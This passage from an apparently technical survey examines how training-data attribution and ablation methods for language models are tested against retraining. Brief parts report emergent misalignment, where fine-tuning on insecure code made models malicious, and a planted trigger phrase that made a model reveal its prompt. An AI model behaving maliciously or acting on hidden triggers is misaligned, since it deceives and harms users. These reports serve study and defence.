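Deng and colleagues studied where such errors come from in related methods that follow training step by step, but left MAGIC to future work. They used the narrow counterfactual described earlier, in which one example is missing from one training step.

A large part of the error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. The existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is the gradient times the learning rate. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter using running averages of the gradient and its square. Removing an example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes both effects. For GPT-2, it raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning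 rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

Most of the remaining error came from extrapolating in a straight line. In the one-parameter example above, step 2 multiplied A's push by 0.9. In a real network, every later step multiplies the push by a matrix that depends on the learning rate and on the curvature of the loss:

(I − ηH) for a step with learning rate η and Hessian H

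The formula uses the curvature along the original run, but removing an example slightly changes the run's path and the curvature along it. Each step therefore adds a small error, larger at higher learning rates, and the errors accumulate over training. On Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation of the corrected method fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the learning rate rose from 0.0000005 to 0.000006. On small digit classifiers, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training, and less well the earlier the batch came.

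This fits what Lee and colleagues found with longer windows, although the methods and tests differ. Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. In small image classifiers, the estimates' rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If the formula works for language models, it could help researchers choose a window length before running the test.

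### Benchmarks built on fine-tuning

Few researchers have the compute to run even these partial tests on many methods, so some have built shared benchmarks. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider the LDS infeasible for larger language models. Their benchmark instead measures whether attribution helps with practical tasks, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

One task is choosing pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues start from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, let each attribution method select text, and train on the selection for 200 steps. With the earlier checkpoint, the average score on seven standard tests was 46.7% for random text and 47.8% for the best attribution method. With the later one, a simple classifier that rates how educational a page is made the best selection (50.6%, against 49.8% for random text). These differences are small, and the task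 measures the benefit of adding data. Matlin and colleagues stress that removing a document, changing its weight and changing the whole mixture are different counterfactuals, and that evidence about one isn't enough to draw conclusions about the others.

In another task, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 5,500 short statements, some of which contained a consistent error, such as Google in place of Microsoft. They collected test questions that the models reliably answered with the planted error, removed the ten training examples per error that each method ranked highest, and retrained. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the false answer to 1% of these questions when the removed examples came from a gradient-based method's ranking, and to 27% when they came from BM25, a standard keyword search. Another gradient-based method did worse than BM25, at 33%.

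Retraining can also reverse a comparison of methods based on how well they find supporting documents, because the documents that state a fact aren't always the ones whose removal lowers accuracy the most. On an older set of true facts, BM25 placed 87% of the documents that support a fact in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient-based method, placed fewer than 4% of them there. But when Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten documents from each ranking and retrained the 8B model, it answered 39% of the questions correctly after BM25's removals and 29% after LESS's.

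The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (October 2026) is the collection of invented facts that Yu and colleagues used to find flaws in attribution methods. It tests only whether methods find the right documents, but gives close control over the data. In one task, they used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B made-up functions that always return the same value, and varied the number of differently worded documents that teach each fact.

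TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but when each fact had 50, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, however many there were. BM25 did well throughout because it could match the unusual function names.

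A low score on this test doesn't prove that a method is wrong about counterfactuals. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one may change nothing, so an accurate leave-one-out score for each would be close to zero. But all 50 together still cause the answer, and a developer who wanted to remove the fact would have to find them all. Of Yu and colleagues' two remedies, the different loss helped a great deal in their retraining test on true facts, but using only the highest-scoring words changed the results by at most six percentage points. So some changes that improve a method's search for known sources have little effect on its counterfactual predictions.

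### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Researchers often want to draw conclusions about pretraining from results like these. For example, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) asked in *Small edits, large models* whether volunteers who add material about animal welfare to Wikipedia influence language models, almost all of which train on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on 236 texts, half written by the volunteers and half unrelated Wikipedia passages, and used MAGIC to score each text. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential texts all came from the volunteers, with each of five seeds. For other questions about the same companies, four to six of the ten did, about as many as expected by chance. When checked against retraining, the scores had a correlation of 1.00.

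This is good evidence that the volunteers' texts affect how well a model predicts writing on animal welfare after fine-tuning on them. Brazilek and colleagues also conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes what language models learn from Wikipedia. But the volunteers' texts made up half of the fine-tuning set. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would be less than one part in 100 million of a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, alongside everything else written about animal welfare. The experiment had no comparison texts on animal welfare by other people, so it cannot show that these particular edits would matter. They may still matter, since Wikipedia often gets extra weight in pretraining, but we can't estimate how much from the fine-tuning result.

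The model's existing knowledge is another obstacle. In DATE-LM, Llama 3.1 8B answered 86% of the factual questions correctly when Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned it without the relevant facts, presumably because it had learned most of the answers in pretraining. Adding the facts, half of them falsified, didn't raise its accuracy on the true ones. Removing true statements from the fine-tuning set could therefore reveal very little about where the model learned them. Invented facts avoid this problem, but they don't reproduce the usual situation in pretraining, where a fact appears many times among related facts and nobody has a complete list of its sources.

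Earlier training can also determine how much a model gains from later data. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC's scores for windows within the arithmetic stage were almost perfect in both cases, with an LDS above 0.99, but they only compared pieces of arithmetic text with each other. The fivefold difference came from pretraining, so a test that holds pretraining fixed cannot detect it.

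LoRA restricts training further by replacing the update to a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, that leaves about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%, whereas pretraining can change all of the weights. The Gemma-2B result shows that MAGIC can predict what LoRA fine-tuning will do, but the same document might have a different effect if training could change the whole network.

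Fine-tuning is also an easy case for methods that extrapolate in a straight line, because it is short, usually has a low learning rate, and starts from a model that already works well. Deng and colleagues found the smallest errors under these conditions, so a high score in fine-tuning probably overstates how well a method would do on pretraining. Bad results are more informative, because a method that cannot find 50 documents among a few thousand after a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to find them among a billion after a long pretraining run.

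Some findings are more likely to carry over to pretraining. Results for groups of documents have been steadier than results for single documents in both the arithmetic and Wikipedia experiments. In the Wikipedia experiments, the volunteers' texts always filled the top ten, but which of their texts appeared there changed with the seed. General flaws in a method, such as a loss function that ignores words the model has learned well, should also matter in pretraining. The size of one document's effect is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on what else the model was trained on.

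### Behaviours that begin in fine-tuning

None of this matters if the behaviour came from fine-tuning. Developers use the later stages of training to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and adopt a certain character, and mistakes in the data for these stages can cause serious problems. A well-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

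In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on this problem in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, each half harmless and half harmful. Their method ranks training examples by how much they strengthen a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, rather than by their effect on one particular answer. They removed the top-ranked examples, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers.

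Removing the top-ranked examples made the models substantially less malicious. Fine-tuning on only the top 10% to 20% could make them more malicious than fine-tuning on everything. With insecure code, the malice score was about 1 out of 100 after fine-tuning on the full dataset and about ten times higher after fine-tuning on the selected part. These are real counterfactual tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They don't require assuming that the result carries over to pretraining, because the question is about the fine-tuning data.

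The same approach worked on ordinary data. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, but its malice score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of conversations that a simple filter rated safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, and its malice score was only 0.8. The filter measures how strongly a conversation activates the malice direction and needs no gradients.

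DATE-LM includes a similar test, with fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares internal representations found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, while LESS did much worse. A safety team choosing between them on that basis alone would have picked the less effective method. When Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples and retrained, the model gave harmful answers to 74% of a set of jailbreak prompts with the representation method and 55% with LESS.

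Retraining at this stage explains only part of the behaviour. It can show that insecure code made a model malicious, but the effect is probably so broad because of what the model learned earlier, which the test holds fixed. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning on fixed sets of examples. Developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from ratings of its own answers, so removing one prompt can also change its later training data.

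## Can data counterfactuals be had without repeated retraining?

Researchers can avoid repeated retraining in two ways. They can replace the retraining test with a measurement that takes less compute and argue that the results would agree, or they can plan a training run so that comparing the finished model with and without some of its data takes little extra compute. The substitute measurements work on existing models if the tester has the weights and the training data, but they are not counterfactual tests. A planned run can provide real counterfactuals, but it has to be set up before the model is trained.

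### One extra training step

The tail-patch score takes little compute and was introduced with TrackStar, an influence method for large training sets. For each query, the tester takes the training examples that an attribution method ranks as most helpful, trains the finished model on them for one more step, and measures how much the probability of the target output rises. If the probability of "Sydney" rises from 60% to 60.5% after an extra step on the 20 travel pages that a method ranked highest, the score is half a percentage point.

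The model has already trained on those pages, so the extra step measures the effect of training on them again. That effect can be smaller or larger than the effect of leaving them out from the start. If the model has memorised a page, its loss on that page is close to zero and so is the gradient. Another step then changes almost nothing, even if the page was the model's only source for a fact. If 480 other pages make the same claim about Sydney, a further step on 20 of them may raise the claim's probability, although leaving those 20 out of training would have made little difference.

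There is also a problem of circularity. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the rise in the log-probability of the target is approximately

η × (query gradient · average gradient of the chosen examples)

where η is the learning rate and the dot is a dot product. Some attribution methods use this same dot product as their score, so the test gives an advantage to methods that look for gradients similar to the query's. In the arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues, such a dot product barely predicted the effect of leaving text out of the next 100 steps.

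### LoRIF on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score to test LoRIF on models too large for them to retrain repeatedly. An influence method used for many queries has to store a gradient for every training example, with one table of numbers per layer. LoRIF approximates each table by a column multiplied by a row, or by the sum of a few such products. With one product, a 100 by 100 table takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000, and the saved space allows larger, more detailed tables.

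The LoRIF paper reports a full LDS test on GPT2-small, using 100 subsets of half the training data and five models per subset. For OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, it reports only tail-patch scores, for 1,000 of each model's own responses. The table gives the best result for each method. LoGRA is the less compressed influence method that LoRIF builds on, GradDot is the plain dot product of gradients, and RepSim compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

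| Method | LDS, GPT2-small | Tail-patch, OLMo-3-7B | Tail-patch, Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.010 | 0.14% | not given |
| GradDot | 0.058 | 0.41% | not given |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 0.55% | 0.18% |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.99% | 0.39% |

The scores for the two large models are not comparable with each other because Li and colleagues used 8 examples per step for one and 48 for the other, with different learning rates. They tuned these settings by hand because they could not reproduce the large batches used in the original training.

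LoRIF came first in every column, but the gaps between methods varied. GradDot's LDS was less than a fifth of LoGRA's, while its tail-patch score on OLMo was three quarters of LoGRA's. The tail-patch score may overrate dot products, but this is only weak evidence because the models and data also differ.

Li and colleagues compared the LDS and the tail-patch score on GPT2-small. Across many methods and settings, the two scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, and they concluded that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS on frontier models. RepSim was furthest from the line. They suspect this is because it doesn't use gradients and so doesn't find the examples that would change the parameters most. It was the only method they compared that doesn't use gradients, so the agreement may hold only among gradient methods. Many of the points were versions of the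 same method with more or less compression, which would produce a line if discarding detail lowers both scores. Apertus also has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT2-small, where they checked the agreement.

They call repeated retraining infeasible for the larger models, which is true on a university server with one or a few GPUs. But the claims concern only fine-tuning data, and the cost would be modest for a company. If the 3.8 million examples for Apertus averaged 512 tokens, the length Li and colleagues cut them to, one pass would cost about $1,900 at the prices used earlier. An LDS test with 100 half-size subsets would cost roughly $90,000. Full-length examples would cost more, but still far less than the $750 million that the same test would cost for the model's pretraining.

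A small experiment supports the tail-patch score with actual retraining. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on 2 million tokens of old books from Project Gutenberg. Their attribution method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model slightly towards a generated sentence and another slightly away from it, then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

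For four generated sentences, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The largest removal, 100 passages, was 0.6% of the training set. Removing DABGO's picks raised the loss on the sentences most. DABGO also had the best tail-patch score for sets of 20 passages, ahead of a keyword search, a text-embedding search and TrackStar.

This agreement is encouraging, but picking one of the four methods at random would give the same winner a quarter of the time, and four sentences are a small sample. Berdoz and colleagues also changed the score to count falls in probability as well as rises. On this corpus, a step on random passages changed the likelihood of a sentence by more than 40% on average, so a large change alone is weak evidence of influence. Because the training set is so small, we can infer little from the test about a model trained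 on trillions of tokens.

### Finding facts that someone planted

Another substitute for retraining is to check whether an attribution method can find training documents whose role is known in advance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that includes such a test for models too large to retrain many times. The library generates invented facts for training, and the test measures how well the method retrieves the training items that logically imply the answer to a question.

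It reports recall at k, which is the share of the correct items that appear among the top k, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across questions of 1 divided by the position of the first correct item. If that item comes first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

High recall doesn't guarantee correct counterfactual predictions, as Jiao and colleagues found when they retrained without the retrieved documents. The test also requires training the model on the invented facts. For an existing model, this means fine-tuning, so the test provides little evidence about how well a method traces what the model learned in pretraining.

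Quirke and colleagues also ran the LDS test where retraining was feasible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets, and averaged the scores over 50 queries.

| Method | What it follows | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | the final model only | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | the final model only, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

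TrackStar, the method recommended for the largest training sets, was the least accurate at predicting the results of retraining. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training. The developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen have not released these checkpoints, so outsiders can apply the two methods only to their own fine-tuning runs.

Quirke and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered biosecurity knowledge out of its training data. The fine-tuning data was 130 million tokens, mostly text containing such knowledge. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test, then trained again without the highest-scoring 10%. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

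This is a real counterfactual on a fairly large model, though it compares only two removals. It is more informative than most fine-tuning tests because the earlier filtering probably left the model with little about the subject from pretraining. Most of its final knowledge of the subject must therefore have come from the data under study.

### The question that influence functions answer

Another way to avoid repeated retraining is to change the target that influence functions are meant to estimate. When they fail to predict the results of retraining, the calculation may be inaccurate, or the formula may accurately estimate something else. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) finds that the second explanation accounts for most of the failure.

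They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while an influence function describes changes near the finished model.
- The damping term λ, which keeps the inverse of the Hessian stable, also penalises parameters for moving away from their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, though the derivation assumes that they don't.
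- The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
- Computing the inverse of the Hessian involves further approximations.

In their experiments, the first three were much larger than the last two. So they defined a target that includes the first three on purpose, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the parameters at the end of training and z for the example to remove, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

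(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) L(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on all N training examples close to their current values. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss function. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions and does not depend on the true labels. The second term favors parameters that increase the loss on z. The third keeps the parameters close to their current values.

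Suppose a model has a single parameter, which is also its prediction for every example, and the loss is half the squared error. Of 100 training examples, 99 have the value 10 and one has the value 110, so the average is 11. Training starts at 0 and stops halfway to the average, at 5.5. Without the example with value 110, the same training would stop halfway to 10, at 5.0, so the true effect of removing it is −0.5. With λ set to zero, the PBRF gives a change of −1.056 and the influence function gives −1.045. These agree to within about 1%, but both are about twice the true effect.

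Bae and colleagues tested the idea by removing 20 random training images, one at a time, from a set of handwritten digits. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the image | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
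| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is rough because it comes from 20 removals, but the difference between the first and last columns is consistent. Noise in the single retraining runs may explain part of that difference, as it did in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) says its estimates approximate the PBRF, because its models had not converged and their loss was not convex. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on a different object rather than an approximate answer to the original question.

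The PBRF helps find faults in an attribution algorithm. If an estimate differs from the PBRF, the error comes from the linear extrapolation or the matrix calculation, both of which a programmer can work on. Bae and colleagues also argue that the PBRF suits practical tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, and that it can be more informative than continued training. In the one-parameter case, for example, continuing without the odd example until the loss stops falling would raise the prediction from 5.5 to 10, almost entirely because of the extra training.

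But agreement with the PBRF cannot show that a model trained without the data would have behaved differently. The PBRF is defined to stay close to the model that saw the data, so it leaves out other ways training might have gone. The table includes networks whose estimates matched the PBRF almost perfectly but had no correlation with retraining, and Bae and colleagues accept that the PBRF and retraining may not align. The PBRF also takes considerable compute at scale. For every example they removed, they trained for half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original network had.

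### Ten experiments in one training run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) still trained on changed data, but reduced the cost by running ten experiments in one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, and replaced 1.8% of the text with material for the experiments. They did the same at three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters. At the prices used earlier, the main run would cost about $4,300, compared with $43,000 for ten separate runs.

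One experiment added the answers to benchmark questions to the training text. Repeating them four times raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19 points. Another experiment trained the model to reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase. A third inserted facts about invented people and places and tested the model on them every 1,000 steps, and a program used the results to adjust how often the facts were inserted. Five of the ten experiments were attempts to replicate published findings, and all five succeeded.

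The experiments must not affect each other. If material for one experiment changes the outcome of another, nobody can tell from a single run which material was responsible. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore tested for interference separately. They took a checkpoint of the ordinary model, trained it for a few more steps with about 1% of the text replaced by one experiment's material, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment's material, and then inserted all of it together.

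The test can detect interference between experiments. When the researchers inserted the answers to the ARC-Easy benchmark, accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference between their own experiments, though the test was unsuitable for one of the ten, on memorising text word for word. The test also covers only a short stretch of training, so it could miss an interaction that takes a whole run to develop.

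The experiments changed the model's other behavior very little. On 10,000 benchmark questions outside the experiments, it answered 55.2% correctly, compared with 55.5% for the original model, which was trained on the same text without the experiments.

Researchers can use planted experiments to study kinds of data, such as how many repetitions it takes to contaminate a benchmark, but not to find which of the ordinary web pages in the other 98% of the text caused a behaviour that someone notices later. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn against combining experiments that change much of the data or target similar behaviours, so the 500 travel pages and a set of Australian history pages might need separate runs.

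The method is still one of the few that could work on a frontier model, because it adds almost nothing to the cost of a training run the developer would pay for anyway. It also doesn't rely on a smaller proxy model. This matters because the effect of contamination grew with model size, and only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the mathematical problems inserted in one experiment. According to Bordt and Pawelczyk, Apertus is one of the few open training runs that include controlled experiments.

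### Removing data by ablation

A developer can also build a model in parts that learn from different data. Disabling the parts that learned from an example then removes its influence, so a data counterfactual takes no more compute than an ablation.

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) avoided repeated retraining of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained an ensemble of networks and averaged their predictions. Each data source, such as an image or an artist, has a code of ones and zeros, with one digit for each network. A network trains on the source only if its digit is 1.

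With six networks, each source can have a different six-digit code with exactly three ones, which mark the networks trained on it. A source with the code 110100 is in the training sets of networks 1, 2 and 4, so disabling those three leaves networks 3, 5 and 6, which were not trained on it. Every other source still has some influence, because a different code with three ones must have at least one of them in position 3, 5 or 6.

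Six networks provide 20 such codes, and the number of codes grows very quickly as networks are added. If Chinchilla's training text came in 1.4 billion documents, 34 networks would be enough to give each document its own code. Each network would train on half of the text, so training all 34 would take as much compute as 17 ordinary trainings and cost about $22 million, whereas retraining once per document would take 1.4 billion trainings. But the ensemble would need 34 forward passes for every output, and a developer would have to want a model built this way.

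Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining on 384 small images. For ablation, they trained an ensemble of 16 networks. For retraining, they trained 385 single networks, one on all the images and the other 384 each with a different image replaced by a black square. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they compared the eight most influential training images with the eight that looked most similar to the picture. The two groups shared at least one image in 272 cases with ablation and 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance.

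The two methods therefore agree with visual similarity about equally often, though they could still pick different images from each other. A faster approximation of the ablations overlapped with visual similarity in 838 cases, far more often than the exact ablations did. Agreement with appearance is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and Dai and Gifford caution against using it as one. Removing whole classes of images, such as all pictures of one digit, gave somewhat better evidence. The ensembles and the retrained networks then generated the missing class less often, by similar amounts.

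Ablating a source in this design also disables half of the ensemble, so the output can change for reasons unrelated to the missing source. Removing two sources with unrelated codes leaves about a quarter of the networks, and removing ten would almost certainly leave none of the 22 in a typical ensemble here. A developer could give 500 travel pages one shared code and remove them together, but would have to choose that grouping before training.

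Dai and Gifford used the complete set of removals to look for outputs that depend on no single source, and found that 14 of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed. The largest change from removing any one source shrank as training sets grew, which is another reason to expect single documents in a large pretraining set to have little measurable effect.

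### Language models with removable datasets

Later work made whole datasets removable from language models. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion parameters, for organisations that want to contribute private data. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes the parts it shares with the other copies, and trains one additional expert on 50 billion tokens of their own data. A router then selects which experts process each token.

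No expert learns from another owner's data, and none of the shared parameters change. Deleting an expert therefore produces the model that would have existed if its owner had never taken part. Seven removable experts give 128 possible combinations of datasets, and testing any of them takes only forward passes. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news articles, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

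An optional last step weakens this guarantee. It tunes the router with all the experts present, on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data, so the router settings that remain after a dataset is removed may still reflect it. Skipping this step keeps the counterfactual exact, and it lowered the average score over 31 tasks only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

Keeping the datasets apart also lowers performance. In a version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, against 51.5 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together, with twice the compute. With equal compute and half the data, the ordinary model averaged 46.3. The guarantee covers only whole separate datasets, so nobody can withdraw the trillion tokens of public text or a single article from the news collection.

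Modular structure alone doesn't make data removable. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model that routes all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, so that experts specialise by subject. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered performance by just 1 percentage point, whereas standard mixture-of-experts models degrade severely. But because the experts train together on one shared dataset, disabling the ones that handle medical text shows what they do in the finished model without removing what the other experts learned from medical text.

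An existing ordinary model has no such separation. Each training step can change every parameter, so one cannot undo a document's effect by disabling a set of components.

### Sharing a replay among many queries

MAGIC needs a separate backward calculation through training, called a replay, for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of replays by measuring several queries at once.

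Let Y be a table with one row per query and one column per training example, where each entry is the influence of that example on that query. A normal replay gives one row. Because differentiation is linear, a replay can equally well start from a weighted sum of queries and return the same weighted sum of their rows:

zᵀY = z₁Y₁ + z₂Y₂ + … + zₖYₖ

The researcher chooses the weights in z. If two queries depend on the training data in nearly the same way, one replay of their sum gives most of both rows. After each replay, a forward calculation through training computes how closely every query's row matches the measured combination. The algorithm then estimates each row as the best mixture of the combinations measured so far.

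The best weights depend on the purpose. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the whole table as accurately as possible, so it concentrates on the queries with the largest influences. The other, SPELL, gives each query equal importance, which suits the LDS because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores.

The test used a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple children's stories. There were 500 queries, and 300 retrained models for each amount of data removed. The table shows the LDS after removing 1% of the passages.

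| Method | 50 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First queries only, used to estimate the rest | 0.27 | 0.41 | |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.45 | |
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 | |
| SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 | |
| MAGIC, one replay per query | | | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL kept about 39% of MAGIC's score, and with a fifth it kept 55%. Results were similar for an image classifier. These scores may be good enough for searching many outputs for a common source. An auditor who needs a reliable answer about one harmful output would do better to run a replay for that output alone. The extra forward calculation offsets some of the saved computation.

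*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes running training several times with every number replaced by a short polynomial, so that each run records how the final parameters respond when the weights of the training examples change in one direction. An algorithm can then use these records to predict any measurement after any set of examples is deleted, and neither has to be chosen before the training runs. A theorem guarantees the accuracy of the predictions if training satisfies a stability condition.

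The overflowing scores reported by Lee and colleagues suggest that stability is doubtful for long runs, and sharing replays does not make MAGIC more stable. Both approaches also need a training run that someone can repeat exactly, with the same data, code and random choices, and their predictions must still be checked by retraining. If the developer kept only the final weights, neither approach can recover how the pretraining data affected the model.

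## Does a cheap ablation settle what a component does?

We can run an ablation without retraining and measure its effect exactly, but what the result means is open to dispute. If ablating an attention head lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 60% to 40%, we know how the network behaves with that head overridden. Researchers usually want to know what the head does when the network runs normally, which the ablation doesn't directly measure.

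An ablation also doesn't show how the model would have turned out if it had never had the head. Other heads would probably have learned to do some of the same work. Finding out would require training a model without the head, which takes as much compute as any other retraining and is just as noisy. In a remark headed "Ablation is not removal" in their paper on COAR, Shah and colleagues explain that setting a component's weights to zero leaves it in place and systematically shifts the network's activity away from its usual range. COAR's scores predict the effect of that shift.

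Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this often happens across a wide range of intervention methods, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. Such inputs can cause behaviour that the network doesn't normally show. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews one example, in which a patch changes the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use, so the model seems to rely on it. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

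### Three ablations, three answers

Researchers mostly choose between three replacement values. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Resampling ablation uses the value it takes on another prompt, picked at random. (In activation patching, the researcher usually picks the other prompt deliberately.)

Suppose a component's value h is either 4 or 6, equally often, and later layers output (h − 5)². On the prompt under study, h is 6, so the output is 1.

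| Ablation | Replacement value | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25 | +24 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Resampling | 4 or 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation indicates that the component lowers the output by 24, mean ablation that it raises the output by 1, and resampling that it has no effect. The component never takes the values 0 or 5, so only resampling gives the later layers a value they normally receive. The resampling result is correct if the question is whether the difference between 4 and 6 matters.

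The three ablations can give different results even without the curve. If the output were simply h, zero ablation would lower it by 6, while mean ablation would lower it by 1, as would resampling on average. The effect measured by zero ablation includes the component's constant contribution of about 5, while the other two measure only what varies between prompts. Whether the constant part should count depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

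Patching between deliberately matched prompts misses components that respond to what the prompts share. In the pair about Barcelona and Beijing, both prompts ask for a country, so patching misses any component that recognises that request. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI had this problem with models that write Python, as they report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching completely missed the part of the model that copied the name. Patching made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits it found were unsatisfying.

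### When two parts do the same job

Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, and both signals are 5. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 5, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Ablating one at a time therefore gives each signal a score of 0, although together they account for the whole output.

A regression over random ablations gives the two signals some credit, but the amount depends on how often the experiment removes them, even when the network is the same. If each signal is missing independently in half of the trials, each gets a score of 2.5. If each is missing in only 5% of trials, the share of filters that COAR ablated in the ResNet-50, both are missing together in one trial out of 400, and the scores fall to 0.25.

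Duplicate training documents, such as the 50 that all taught one invented fact, behave the same way. Retraining doesn't prevent this problem, and testing each additional combination of documents takes another training run.

Attention heads can create redundancy on their own, because the weights a head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating the score behind either of the first two weights moves that weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

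The slope of the output with respect to either score is also zero, so attribution patching misses them too. Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in all the language models they tested. They compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. The fact that stopping either soldier alone would not have saved the prisoner doesn't make both of them innocent.

Looking for redundant pairs by brute force is feasible. A model of Chinchilla's size with 5,000 attention heads has about 12.5 million pairs, and ablating every pair on one 1,024-token prompt would cost about $4,000 at the prices used earlier. Ablating every group of three would cost about $6.7 million, five times as much as retraining the model.

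### Later layers that compensate

Components can also compensate for each other without doing the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and could have explained the compensation.

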